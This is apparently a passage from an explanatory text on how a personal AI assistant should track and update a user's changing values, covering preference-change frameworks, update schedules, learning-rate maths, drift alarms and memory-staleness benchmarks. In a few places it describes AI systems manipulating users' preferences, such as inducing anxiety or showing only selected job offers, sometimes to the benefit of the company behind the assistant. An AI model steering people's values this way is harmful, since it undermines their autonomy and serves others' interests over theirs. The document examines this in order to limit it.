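Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to be the safe choice. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could reach. It then rules out any policy that another allowed policy beats. Suppose Ana's present job scores 6 on career, 6 on family and 5 on the environment. Both old and new Ana rate it at 5.7. Old Ana would rate job B lower, at 5.6, and new Ana would rate job A lower, at 4.8, so the assistant could recommend neither. If the present job scored only 4 on career and family, both selves would rate it at 4.3. Both offers would then pass, and the rule would give no way to choose between them.

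ParetoUD also doesn't prevent all unwelcome influence. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD lets the system make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves agree that two units are better than one, but the anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5, while the original Charlie rated his at −1.

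Carroll and colleagues then use Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the ratings can treat them differently. To distinguish them, a system needs information that the ratings leave out, such as how the new values came about.

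### Governing how values form

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They propose "constructive alignment", which treats alignment as the task of governing how people's values form over time. A person's preferences have layers in their model, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

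- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the layers against one another, for example by helping someone earn more for her family through work that leaves no time for them.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not, looking back, wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** there are limits on how far and how fast the system may move her preferences.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
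- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The system adds up the gap over time. Suppose that without the assistant Ana's career weight would have fallen evenly from 0.5 to 0.2 over four years. An assistant that kept it at 0.5 by showing her only ambitious jobs would create yearly gaps of 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.3, totaling 0.75. One that pushed it to 0.2 within the first year would create gaps totaling 0.45. So preventing a change counts as influence too, and here it counts for more than speeding the change up.

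In practice, nobody can observe what Ana would have preferred if she had never had an assistant. The measure also compares average expected preferences, so a system equally likely to push her towards career or family could appear to have no influence. And it limits the amount of change regardless of the cause, so it could allow slow manipulation but rule out a sudden, well-founded change of mind prompted by something true that the assistant told her.

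Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the "as judged by themselves" test, because the system helped to shape the person who looks back. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to catch such cases, but they don't say how to measure most of those constraints or where to set the limits. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide if someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. Their list of what to watch is more useful to a proxy than a single score would be, but it isn't a working method.

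### Questions to ask before changing the weights

Whoever maintains Ana's model should begin by finding out what she has learned. If only the facts about the jobs have changed, the maintainer should correct the scores and keep the weights. If her new priority rests on a false belief, the assistant should show her the evidence and ask again. It should also ask whether she would feel the same if her circumstances improved. A woman who no longer wants promotion, but would take it at a firm that promoted mothers, has lowered her expectations more than the importance she places on her career.

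The assistant should next check whether Ana knows how the change came about and still endorses it. This means telling her about its own part, including which jobs it showed her and which it left out. It should ask separately about the result and the method, since she may be glad of one and angry about the other. To keep her new values from deciding her answer, it can ask whether she would allow the same method to be used on another of her values without knowing how it would change that value. The adoptive father might well say no, even though he wouldn't give up his child.

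It also helps to know whether Ana could have stopped or reversed the change, and who benefited from it. A change that makes her easier to please, or more profitable for the company behind the assistant, needs a closer look. The assistant is badly placed to review such changes, so someone else should be able to examine the record of what it showed her.

If a change fails one of these tests, the assistant still shouldn't restore the old weights, because Ana no longer holds them and they may be just as much a product of somebody's influence. The assistant should keep both sets of weights, explain its doubts to her, and avoid taking any step on her behalf that would be hard to undo. If she still wants job B after hearing the doubts, the assistant should follow her choice, unless she is in a temporary state and can wait a day.

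Ana's own case is easier, and the assistant should follow the change in her priorities. They moved over four years, she can say what changed them, and she would take the same view of the two jobs even if her employer treated mothers better.

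## Choosing when and how fast to update

The assistant has good reason to follow the change in Ana's priorities, but it could still do so too late. It can't notice the change until it collects new evidence, and how closely the model then fits her depends on how much the assistant adjusts it after each new answer.

### Four schedules

An assistant can update a value model on fixed dates, after life events, when an alarm shows that its predictions are getting worse, or after every interaction.

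| Schedule | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | An interview each time, whether or not anything has changed | A change soon after one interview goes unnoticed until the next |
| After events | Many interviews that find no change, and someone has to report the events | It misses slow drift |
| Drift alarm | A running record of predictions and of what the person really chose | It sounds for noise, sounds late or never sounds |
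| Continuous | Computing after every interaction | The model follows moods and slips, and nobody checks the result |

Reviewing the model on fixed dates works even when the assistant has no sign that the model is wrong. A stale model can give confident answers, so an assistant that asks only when it is unsure may never discover the problem. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 40 simulated users, played by a language model, asked a household robot for things like their favourite drink. One version of the robot's software asked a question only when its memory held nothing relevant, so it stopped asking once it had notes on a user. When the researchers changed the users' preferences, it kept applying its old notes. In the final test it got only 35.7% of tasks right, compared with 44.8% for software with no memory.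 A version that never asked beforehand but accepted corrections after its mistakes reached 68.3%.

Continuous updating would catch the slow drift that checks after events miss, and it needs no interviews, but it treats every interaction as equally good evidence. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) sorted the papers of 100 researchers by date and divided them into five periods. One method they tested kept fine-tuning a personal model on everything a researcher had written so far. They scored each model by how much the wording of its abstracts overlapped with the researcher's own. The fine-tuning method's score fell from 0.319 in the first test period to 0.282 in the fourth, when a model with no personal training scored 0.298. On product reviews by 100 shoppers, the same method declined less and stayed just ahead of the model without personal training.

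### How far one answer should move the model

A moving average is the simplest update rule:

new model = (1 − λ) × old model + λ × new evidence

The learning rate, λ, is the share of the gap between the model and the newest evidence that one update closes. If Ana's career weight is 0.50 in the model and 0.40 in a new interview, an update with a λ of 0.3 changes the model's weight to 0.47.

Suppose first that her weight drifts by *v* between updates and that the interviews contain no noise. Call the gap just before an update *G*. The update closes λ*G* of it, and by the next update she has drifted by another *v*. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal:

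λ*G* = *v*, so *G* = *v*/λ

Since she moves by *v* between updates, the model settles at 1/λ updates behind her, a gap of *v*/λ, just before each update. Just after each update, the gap is smaller by *v*.

Now suppose that her weight stays the same, but each interview adds independent noise with variance σ² (the average squared error). An update multiplies the noise variance already in the model, *V*, by (1 − λ)² and adds λ²σ² from the new interview. The variance settles when the update leaves it unchanged:

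*V* = (1 − λ)²*V* + λ²σ², so *V* = σ²λ/(2 − λ)

A larger λ therefore makes the model follow changes in the person's values more quickly, but also makes it less smooth. Ana's career weight fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over four years, or 0.075 a year. The table assumes one interview a year and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last two columns leave out the noise and assume that her weight stays at 0.2 after the fourth year.

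| λ | Years behind, once the lag settles | Noise left in the model (standard deviation) | Model's career weight after four years | First year it recommends job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |

Ana came to prefer job B after about eighteen months, so the higher rates look better here. But at the first yearly interview she still preferred job A, because her true weight was 0.425, above the boundary of 0.39. If the noise follows a bell curve, an assistant with λ at 1 would have had a 36% chance of wrongly switching to job B that year. With λ at 0.5 and an accurate first model, the chance would have been 7%.

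A more elaborate rule could also estimate the yearly trend and add it on, which would remove the lag while the trend lasted but overshoot when Ana's weight stopped falling.

### Matching the learning rate to drift and noise

The best λ depends on how large the drift is compared with the noise. Engineers work it out with the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that moves at random and that they can only measure imprecisely. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use it to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. The filter keeps a figure for the model's own uncertainty, *w*, as a variance. Call the variance that drift adds between updates *q*, and the noise variance of one answer *r*. Each update then takes two steps:

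- λ = (*w* + *q*) ÷ (*w* + *q* + *r*)
- new *w* = (1 − λ) × (*w* + *q*)

The first line calculates λ by dividing the uncertainty in the model by the total uncertainty in the model and the new answer. If the model is very uncertain, λ is close to 1 and the new answer nearly replaces the old estimate, whereas a very noisy answer brings λ close to 0 and leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

After many updates, *w* and λ settle. The first line then gives *w* + *q* = λ*r*/(1 − λ), and putting that into the second gives *w* = λ*r*. Combining the two:

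λ*r* + *q* = λ*r*/(1 − λ), so λ²/(1 − λ) = *q*/*r*

With a noise variance of 1, the best learning rate λ is about 0.10 when the drift variance is 0.01 and about 0.27 when it is 0.1. A tenfold increase in drift variance raises the best learning rate less than threefold. As *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out, only the ratios of the variances matter, so the scale of the questionnaire makes no difference.

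In the Dutch panel, a year's drift was about 0.18 and the noise in one score was about 0.92, so the best λ for a yearly questionnaire is about 0.18. If the assistant instead averages four scores every three years, λ should be about 0.5, because the average is less noisy than a single score and Ana has had longer to change.

The learning rate should also start high. If the assistant has only one interview so far and the drift variance is 0.01, the best λ is 0.50 for the second interview, 0.34 for the third and 0.26 for the fourth, which is close to taking a plain average. It then falls slowly towards 0.10. If a major life event, such as moving abroad, adds a drift variance of 1 all at once, λ rises to about 0.5 for the next interview, so the model can catch up quickly without following every later answer so closely.

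All this assumes that the assistant knows how much of the variation is drift. Piray and Daw point out that drift and noise both make answers more surprising but require opposite responses. The order of the answers distinguishes them. If Ana rates her career 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 over six interviews, each answer resembles the one before, which suggests drift. The same ratings in the order 6, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5 look like noise. A learner that can't recognise noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast, which Piray and Daw suggest happens in anxiety. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ana, and waiting for six yearly interviews to reveal it would take too long. It should therefore begin with estimates of drift and noise from panel surveys and adjust them as her answers accumulate.

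### How long to wait between interviews

Suppose a full round of interviews costs Ana *c* hours, including the time she spends going over the results, and leaves the model accurate. The model then starts to go stale, and the time she loses each month through bad advice grows by *g* hours every month. After *t* months she is losing *gt* hours a month. Over an interval of *T* months, that adds up to *gT*²/2. Spread over the interval, the two costs come to:

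cost per month = *c*/*T* + *gT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/*g*)

If *c* is 8 hours and *g* is 0.01, the best interval is √1600, or 40 months. These numbers are only illustrative. If the assistant also managed Ana's savings, so that stale advice did her four times as much harm, the best interval would halve to 20 months. At a hundred times the harm, it would fall to 4 months. A poor estimate of *g* has a limited effect. Interviewing her every 20 or every 80 months, instead of every 40, raises the combined loss from interviews and stale advice from 0.4 to 0.5 hours a month.

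The formula assumes that the loss grows steadily. This assumption is reasonable if values wander at random, because the average squared distance from the old value then grows in proportion to time. It fits Ana less well, because her values drifted in one direction and the model's advice about the two jobs stayed right for the first eighteen months.

Companies that run machine-learning systems have a similar problem. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds up a staleness cost for every period a company keeps an old model and a retraining cost each time it replaces one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of choosing retraining dates. In one test, the models predicted whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. The lowest-cost schedule, calculated in hindsight, retrained the model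 5.6 times on average when the retraining cost was low, and never when it was nine times as high. A standard drift alarm retrained it about once in both cases, because its trigger doesn't depend on cost.

Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts how well the current model and its possible replacements would perform, and it came closer to the best schedule. But it learns from the records of several earlier models, and an assistant that has just met Ana has no such records.

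### How a drift alarm works

The Page-Hinkley test is one of the simplest drift alarms. Applied to a value model, it works like this:

1. After each prediction, record how far it was from what the person really chose or said.
2. Subtract the average error so far, and also a small tolerance for differences too small to matter.
3. Add the result to a running total, but never let the total fall below zero.
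4. Sound the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The version in *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) also shrinks the old total a little at each step, so older errors count for less.

Suppose Ana rates one job advert out of 10 every month, and the assistant predicts her rating beforehand. When the model was new, its average error was 1.0. The tolerance is 0.3 and the threshold is 3, so each month adds the error minus 1.3:

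| Month | Error | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +0.6 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +0.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | +0.5 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 2.4 | +1.1 | 3.8 (alarm) |

In month 3 Ana was just having a bad day. Her values began to change in month 6, and the alarm sounded three months later. With a threshold of 1.5, it would have sounded falsely in month 3. With a tolerance of 1.0, the total would never have passed 0.9, so the assistant would have missed the change. *FLAME* (2024) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with a higher threshold giving fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

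The example keeps the average error fixed at 1.0. The usual test recalculates it after every observation, which makes slow drift harder to detect because the growing errors also raise the average.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, handles slow drift better. It adds each new observation to a window of past ones. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) explains, ADWIN then looks for a point that divides the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports drift and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which gives a gradual shift time to show up.

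Neither test is reliable enough to change Ana's weights by itself. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) reports that in preliminary experiments, common detectors, including these two, could be slow, raise many false alarms and miss many changes. Both were also designed for long streams of data, and Ana supplies only twelve ratings a year. If the assistant chooses for her, it may have no errors to count, because it never sees what she would have chosen. For either test to keep working, the assistant has to leave some choices to her and record its predictions before she makes them.

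Alarms can greatly reduce the number of updates where data is plentiful. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts a language model to each user's writing. For every new batch of texts, the system measures how much worse the personal model predicts them than a general model does. It keeps a running total of these differences, much as the Page-Hinkley test does, and updates the personal model when the total reaches a threshold. At a low threshold, it made just under half as many updates as a system that updated after every batch, and kept about 99% of the improvement in word overlap. At a higher threshold, it made 26 to 36% as many and kept about 94%. The test measured how well the system imitated reviews and abstracts, so it provides little evidence about how often a model of someone's priorities needs updating.

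### Giving recent preferences more weight in training

An assistant that stores Ana's values as three numbers can apply the moving average directly. One that trains a language model on her choices needs another way to favour recent evidence. In direct preference optimization, a common training method, developers give a model pairs of responses and train it to favour the ones people preferred. The method normally counts old and new preferences equally. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the influence of each comparison by a discount that depends on its age:

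weight = γ^age, where γ is between 0 and 1 and the newest comparison has an age of 0

With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 14 time steps ago counts about half as much as the newest. The discount works in training like the moving average for a single weight, with 1 − γ in place of λ, and it involves the same trade-off. In a moving average with one answer per time step, a γ of 0.95 leaves as much noise as a plain average of 39 answers, while a γ of 0.5 leaves as much as a plain average of three.

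Son and colleagues tested the method on datasets whose preferences they changed, suddenly or gradually, over 100 time steps. When many preferences had flipped shortly before the end, it predicted the new ones up to 20% more accurately than ordinary training. Under gradual change it was more than 10% more accurate on one dataset, and it did no worse than ordinary training when nothing changed. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped, much as changing the date in the prompt had done little to improve Zhang and Ma's digital twins.

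Data from real people also supports giving recent evidence more weight. Xie and colleagues gave a language model different parts of a user's history and measured how well it predicted that person's later texts. The most recent part worked best for both product reviews and academic abstracts. For abstracts, using an author's oldest work gave slightly worse predictions than using no history. But people's subjects and style change along with their preferences, so changing values can't explain the whole difference.

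Discounting old answers makes the model less accurate when the newest ones are noise. Every change in Son and colleagues' datasets was real because the researchers had put it there. Keswani and colleagues argue that extra weight on recent choices suits someone who has really changed, while someone who wavers needs a training method that tolerates random errors. Suppose Ana's career weight is steady at 0.5, but her answer after a bad week suggests 0.25. With γ at 0.5, that answer makes up half the average, so the model's estimate drops to 0.375 and the model switches to job B. With γ at 0.95 and a long record, the estimate drops by only about 0.01.

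Kim and Kim tried to solve this by choosing which interactions to train on. They score each new text by how much worse the personal model predicts it than the general model does, and add points if it is plausible under the general model, to keep out gibberish. They then train on the top 30%. On abstracts, this gave an overlap score of 0.324, compared with 0.300 for training on everything. But a random 30% scored 0.312, so about half of the gain came from training on less. On reviews, the chosen texts beat the random ones by only 0.001. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their method can score passing noise or a sudden change of topic as drift. For example, a text that Ana wrote in an unusual mood could be well written and surprising enough to be chosen, but still be a poor guide to what she values.

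### A sample schedule

No single schedule covers every kind of change, so Ana's assistant could combine all four:

- In the first few months, hold three interviews on separate occasions and average them. This amounts to a λ of a half for the second and a third for the third.
- Every year, ask a few short questions about how she weighs career against family, and use a λ of about 0.2.
- Every three years, hold a full round of interviews on several different days, and use a λ of about 0.5. Every two years would be better while she is in her twenties and thirties.
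- After a major life event, hold extra interviews, and raise λ for the later ones.
- Between interviews, keep comparing predictions with the choices she makes herself. If the alarm sounds, ask her what has changed before touching the weights.
- Before any high-stakes or irreversible act, ask her again, however recent the last interview and however confident the model.

The last rule needs its own calculation because the interval formula spreads losses over many small decisions. For a single act, the assistant should multiply the chance that its model is wrong by the harm that would result, and ask if this expected loss is greater than the burden of asking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Ana no longer wants job A, and that taking the wrong job would be as bad for her as losing 500 hours. The expected loss from accepting without asking is 25 hours, while answering the question takes her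 ten minutes.

Before an AI assistant accepts a job offer on someone's behalf, it should tell the person what it is about to do and which of their priorities led to it, then wait for a clear answer. If the acceptance can't be undone and the deadline allows, the assistant should ask again a few days later in case the first answer came from a passing mood. If the person doesn't reply, it should ask the employer for more time instead of accepting.

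## Making an AI system drop the old view

Ana has confirmed that family now comes before her career, and the assistant has recorded the change. It may still recommend job A, because recording a new view doesn't remove the old one. How much of the old view remains depends on how the assistant stores her values.

### What each kind of update leaves behind

Weights are the easiest to update. The assistant can overwrite Ana's career weight of 0.5 with 0.2, or refit all three weights to her recent choices. If it uses a moving average instead, the old weight's share of the average is (1 − λ)^*n* after *n* updates. With λ at 0.2, that share is still 33% after five updates, but anyone can calculate it and set it to zero.

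A written profile is harder to correct. Ana's might open with the sentence "Ana puts her career first" and include, three paragraphs later, that she would move abroad for the right job. If the assistant corrects only the first sentence, a language model can still infer the old priority from the second. Rewriting the whole profile from her recent answers avoids this problem, but loses anything that appeared only in her older answers.

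When Ana asks for advice, a growing memory can put entries for both her old view and her new one in the prompt.

With a fine-tuned model, further training on recent conversations changes the parameters, but nobody can look up what is left of the old view. The system that Xie and colleagues built limits the problem by keeping everything personal in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model that itself stays the same. A second network generates the adapter from a compact numerical summary of the user. Before this network reads a new batch of the user's texts, it partly resets the summary:

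starting summary = (1 − Λ) × generic summary + Λ × previous summary

During training, the system learns a separate Λ for each part of the summary. A part with Λ near 1 carries over almost unchanged, and a part with Λ near 0 starts afresh. But no part has a label such as "career", so Ana couldn't check whether the right one was reset. The assistant can instead discard the adapter and generate a new one from records it has selected, if it has kept them.

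### A test that offers the old preference as an answer

Real conversations don't show when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues simulated the users in HorizonBench. Their software gives each user a set of preferences and sometimes changes two to five of them after a life event. Language models then write six months of conversations that fit these preferences and events. The user tells the assistant about the event but not what she now prefers, although some histories include later conversations that express the new preference.

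One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant she finds stories and imagery comforting. Her restaurant then has a fire and later wins a national award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The model being tested has to choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the debate. Another tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which would have suited her in September. The other three use styles she never asked for.

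The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns of conversation. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed since the user first expressed it. The researchers kept only questions that five language models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removes questions with obvious answers, but it also means a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

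Of the 25 models tested on the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct, and ten scored below 20%. One of the four wrong replies matches the old preference, so it would account for 25% of errors if they were spread evenly. All 25 models chose that reply more often, in 29.2% of their errors on average. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

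These differences are small. The models averaged only 27.9% accuracy on preferences that had never changed, so most of their errors did not come from relying on an outdated preference. The excess of outdated answers also depends heavily on which language model wrote the conversations. Outdated answers made up 38.2% of errors on the questions generated with OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on those generated with two other models, close to the share expected by chance. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets.

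Forgetting doesn't explain the outdated answers. In a separate set of questions with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference no more than two weeks before the test, 47.7% of errors were answers that matched the old preference. Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help. In two of the three sets, the models were less accurate when the user had expressed the new preference more often than the old one.

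### What one plain sentence does

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They first gave each model the full history, then only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any expressing the new preference. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user says what changed, after which event, and what she prefers now.

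| What the model was given | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the models' errors. The added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the new preference did almost as well, so the improvement didn't come just from repeating words from the correct reply.

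People can usually work out the change. For 60 questions, three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then picked the new preference from a list of five. The majority chose the intended preference 86.7% of the time. Their task was easier than the models', but the result shows that most questions have a reasonable answer. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history, so some of its other errors may come from ambiguous questions. GPT-6 Astra scored only 33.3%.

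An assistant should not infer new preferences from life events. In HorizonBench, the software decides that the award changed what the restaurant owner wants. In the researchers' survey of real people, large changes followed fewer than one in five events, so an assistant that assumed a change after every promotion or diagnosis would usually be wrong. The added sentence contains what a real user could say if the assistant asked her. So when the assistant asks Ana about her priorities after a life event, it should store her answer in plain words, with the old view, the new view and the date.

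### Why search misses the conversation that matters

Most assistants search the conversation history for passages that resemble the question and put only those in the prompt, instead of rereading months of conversation before each reply. Li and colleagues tested this on five models with one search method that matches words, two that compare meanings, and one that takes the latest messages. Every method made every model less accurate on changed preferences than it was with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. The old preference also accounted for a larger share of the errors, at 37 to 47%.

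The search fails because the passage about the life event doesn't resemble the question. If Ana asks whether she should apply for a post in another city, a search for similar passages will find her old remarks about promotions and salaries. It will probably miss her remark that her father had come home from hospital and needed help with the stairs, because it didn't mention jobs. In HorizonBench, the word-matching search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

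Memory tools didn't solve the problem. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract memories from conversations as they happen, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1 answering the questions, compared with 19.3% when GPT-4.1 had the full history. The two newer models did worse from their own notes than from the conversations, although the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed and why. If a model doesn't recognise a change when it writes its notes, the notes won't show that change later.

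### When one change affects other memories

A new fact can also make memories on other subjects out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. She doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans her commute should stop suggesting the bike.

Their benchmark has 400 scenarios, which they hid in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In half of them, the old and new remarks concern the same subject, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one area affects another, as with the broken leg. Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user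 rides every day. The third asks for ordinary help, such as a commuting plan, and mentions neither fact.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine language models tested, with 55.2% correct overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with CUPMem, a memory system that the researchers built themselves:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same subject | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | CUPMem, same subject | CUPMem, knock-on |
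|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Asks for ordinary help | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but answered as if the fact were still true when the question assumed it was. This matters for Ana because her own questions may contain old assumptions. If she asks which job is better for someone as ambitious as she is, the assistant should mention that she recently put family first and ask which priority she has in mind.

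Existing memory tools also did badly on this test. The best of five, LightMem, scored 17.8%. On the first two types of question, its search found the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it often answered from the old evidence. The problem was how it stored new information. When a new fact arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar memories, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It flagged the outdated memory for change in only 3.3% of those cases.

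CUPMem checks old memories as soon as new information arrives. It looks for entries on the same subject and in other areas the information might affect, then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. When it answers a question, it treats only the active entries as current. Adding CUPMem to GPT-4o-mini raised the model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the combination did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests for ordinary help, which is mostly what people ask an assistant for, so blocking an outdated assumption evidently doesn't guarantee advice that fits the new situation.

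The "unknown" mark is especially useful for values. If Ana's father falls ill, the assistant doesn't know whether she would still move abroad for work. The mark signals that it should ask her instead of keeping the old answer or inventing a new one.

STALE is mainly about circumstances, which often change only for a while. The cyclist's leg will heal, so the assistant should suspend the entry about cycling and return to it in a few months. Some of the benchmark's inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The answer scored as correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a real person might be on holiday.

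### Keeping old entries as history

Erasing an old view would be the simplest way to stop it from interfering, and there is good evidence that old views do interfere. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement. When the list held the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

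This result probably overstates the effect for personal values, because the outdated statements often agreed with common knowledge while the updates were invented. One list first gave the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* correctly as Pierre Beaumarchais, then changed it to Thomas Kyd. A model has no general knowledge that would favor Ana's old priorities in the same way. Still, the result is a good reason to keep outdated entries out of the prompt when the question is about the present.

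Erasing Ana's old entries would cause other problems. She may ask why the assistant recommended job A four years ago. Her next few answers may show that the apparent change was a passing mood, in which case the assistant has to restore the old view. It also needs her past answers to estimate how much of their variation is drift and how much is noise. Unless she asks the assistant to delete the old entries, it should date them and keep them as history.

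Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that does this and also follows knock-on effects. It links each memory to the ones that rest on it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system marks that memory as superseded and follows the links. A belief that the old memory supported now needs checking, and a decision based on that belief counts only as history. Everything else stays active. Applied to Ana's memory, the system would mark entries like this:

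| Entry | Link to the old priority | New status |
|---|---|---|
| Career matters more to Ana than family | New evidence replaces it | Superseded |
| Ana would move abroad for a promotion | The old priority supported it | Needs checking |
| The assistant advised her to apply for job A | It relied on her willingness to move | History only |
| Ana enjoys managing a team | None | Active |

Links are better than similarity for deciding which entries to retire. The last entry, for example, is also about work, so a system that retired everything resembling the old priority would wrongly retire it too.

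Wang and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions about 100 invented cases. It answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Another method, which had a language model rewrite old memories in place, scored 63% overall. It scored only 42% on questions about the past because it had overwritten the answers.

The evidence for following the links is weaker. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model answering the question nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Most of the benefit came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without that check, the system wrongly answered 50 of the 100 questions that contained such an assumption, instead of 3.

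The researchers also supplied the links between old memories by hand. An assistant with years of notes on Ana would have to find those links itself, which is much harder. It could make this easier by recording the reasons for its inferences as it makes them. For example, when it infers from her career priority that she would move abroad, it should record that priority with the inference.

### Tests against real people over time

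All these benchmarks use invented users or facts, so they can't measure how often a model of a real person goes out of date. Two studies with real panels come closer, but neither measures staleness separately from other errors.

Jia and colleagues built their profiles, or personas, from LISS, a long-running Dutch panel that repeats its core questionnaires and also sends out one-off surveys. One test used personas built from core questionnaires from before 2023 to predict answers to later one-off surveys, and the other used personas built from earlier one-off surveys to predict answers to later core questionnaires. Each test covered 500 people. On the core questionnaires, the best model matched 51.5% of answers when given only background details such as age and household. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and a search through them raised this by only 2.1 points.

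The personas weren't given the person's earlier answer to the question being predicted, so an error couldn't be traced to an old answer. The researchers also didn't score changed and unchanged views separately. The LISS panel repeats its core questions, so researchers could look up each person's earlier answers, sort the questions by whether the answer had changed, and check whether the persona's errors matched the old answers.

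Zhang and Ma used a pandemic panel that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. They gave each digital twin a person's basic details and some of their answers from one survey, then asked it to predict the person's remaining answers from the same survey. Most models were 75 to 80% accurate on the August 2020 survey. But the researchers rebuilt the twins with new answers for every survey, so no twin relied on out-of-date answers.

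Researchers could use the same data to measure staleness by building one set of twins from the first survey and never updating them. On each later survey, they could compare the accuracy of these frozen twins with that of fresh twins that had the same amount of information. The difference would be the accuracy lost by not updating, and it should grow with time if people's views were really drifting.

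*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) takes changes in preference from real social media activity instead of inventing them. The benchmark covers 200 users and more than a million events, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. But to protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's history from that pool. An apparent change of taste may therefore be a switch from one person's activity to another's. The records also cover only 30 days, which is too short to show much about values.

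### How to audit an update

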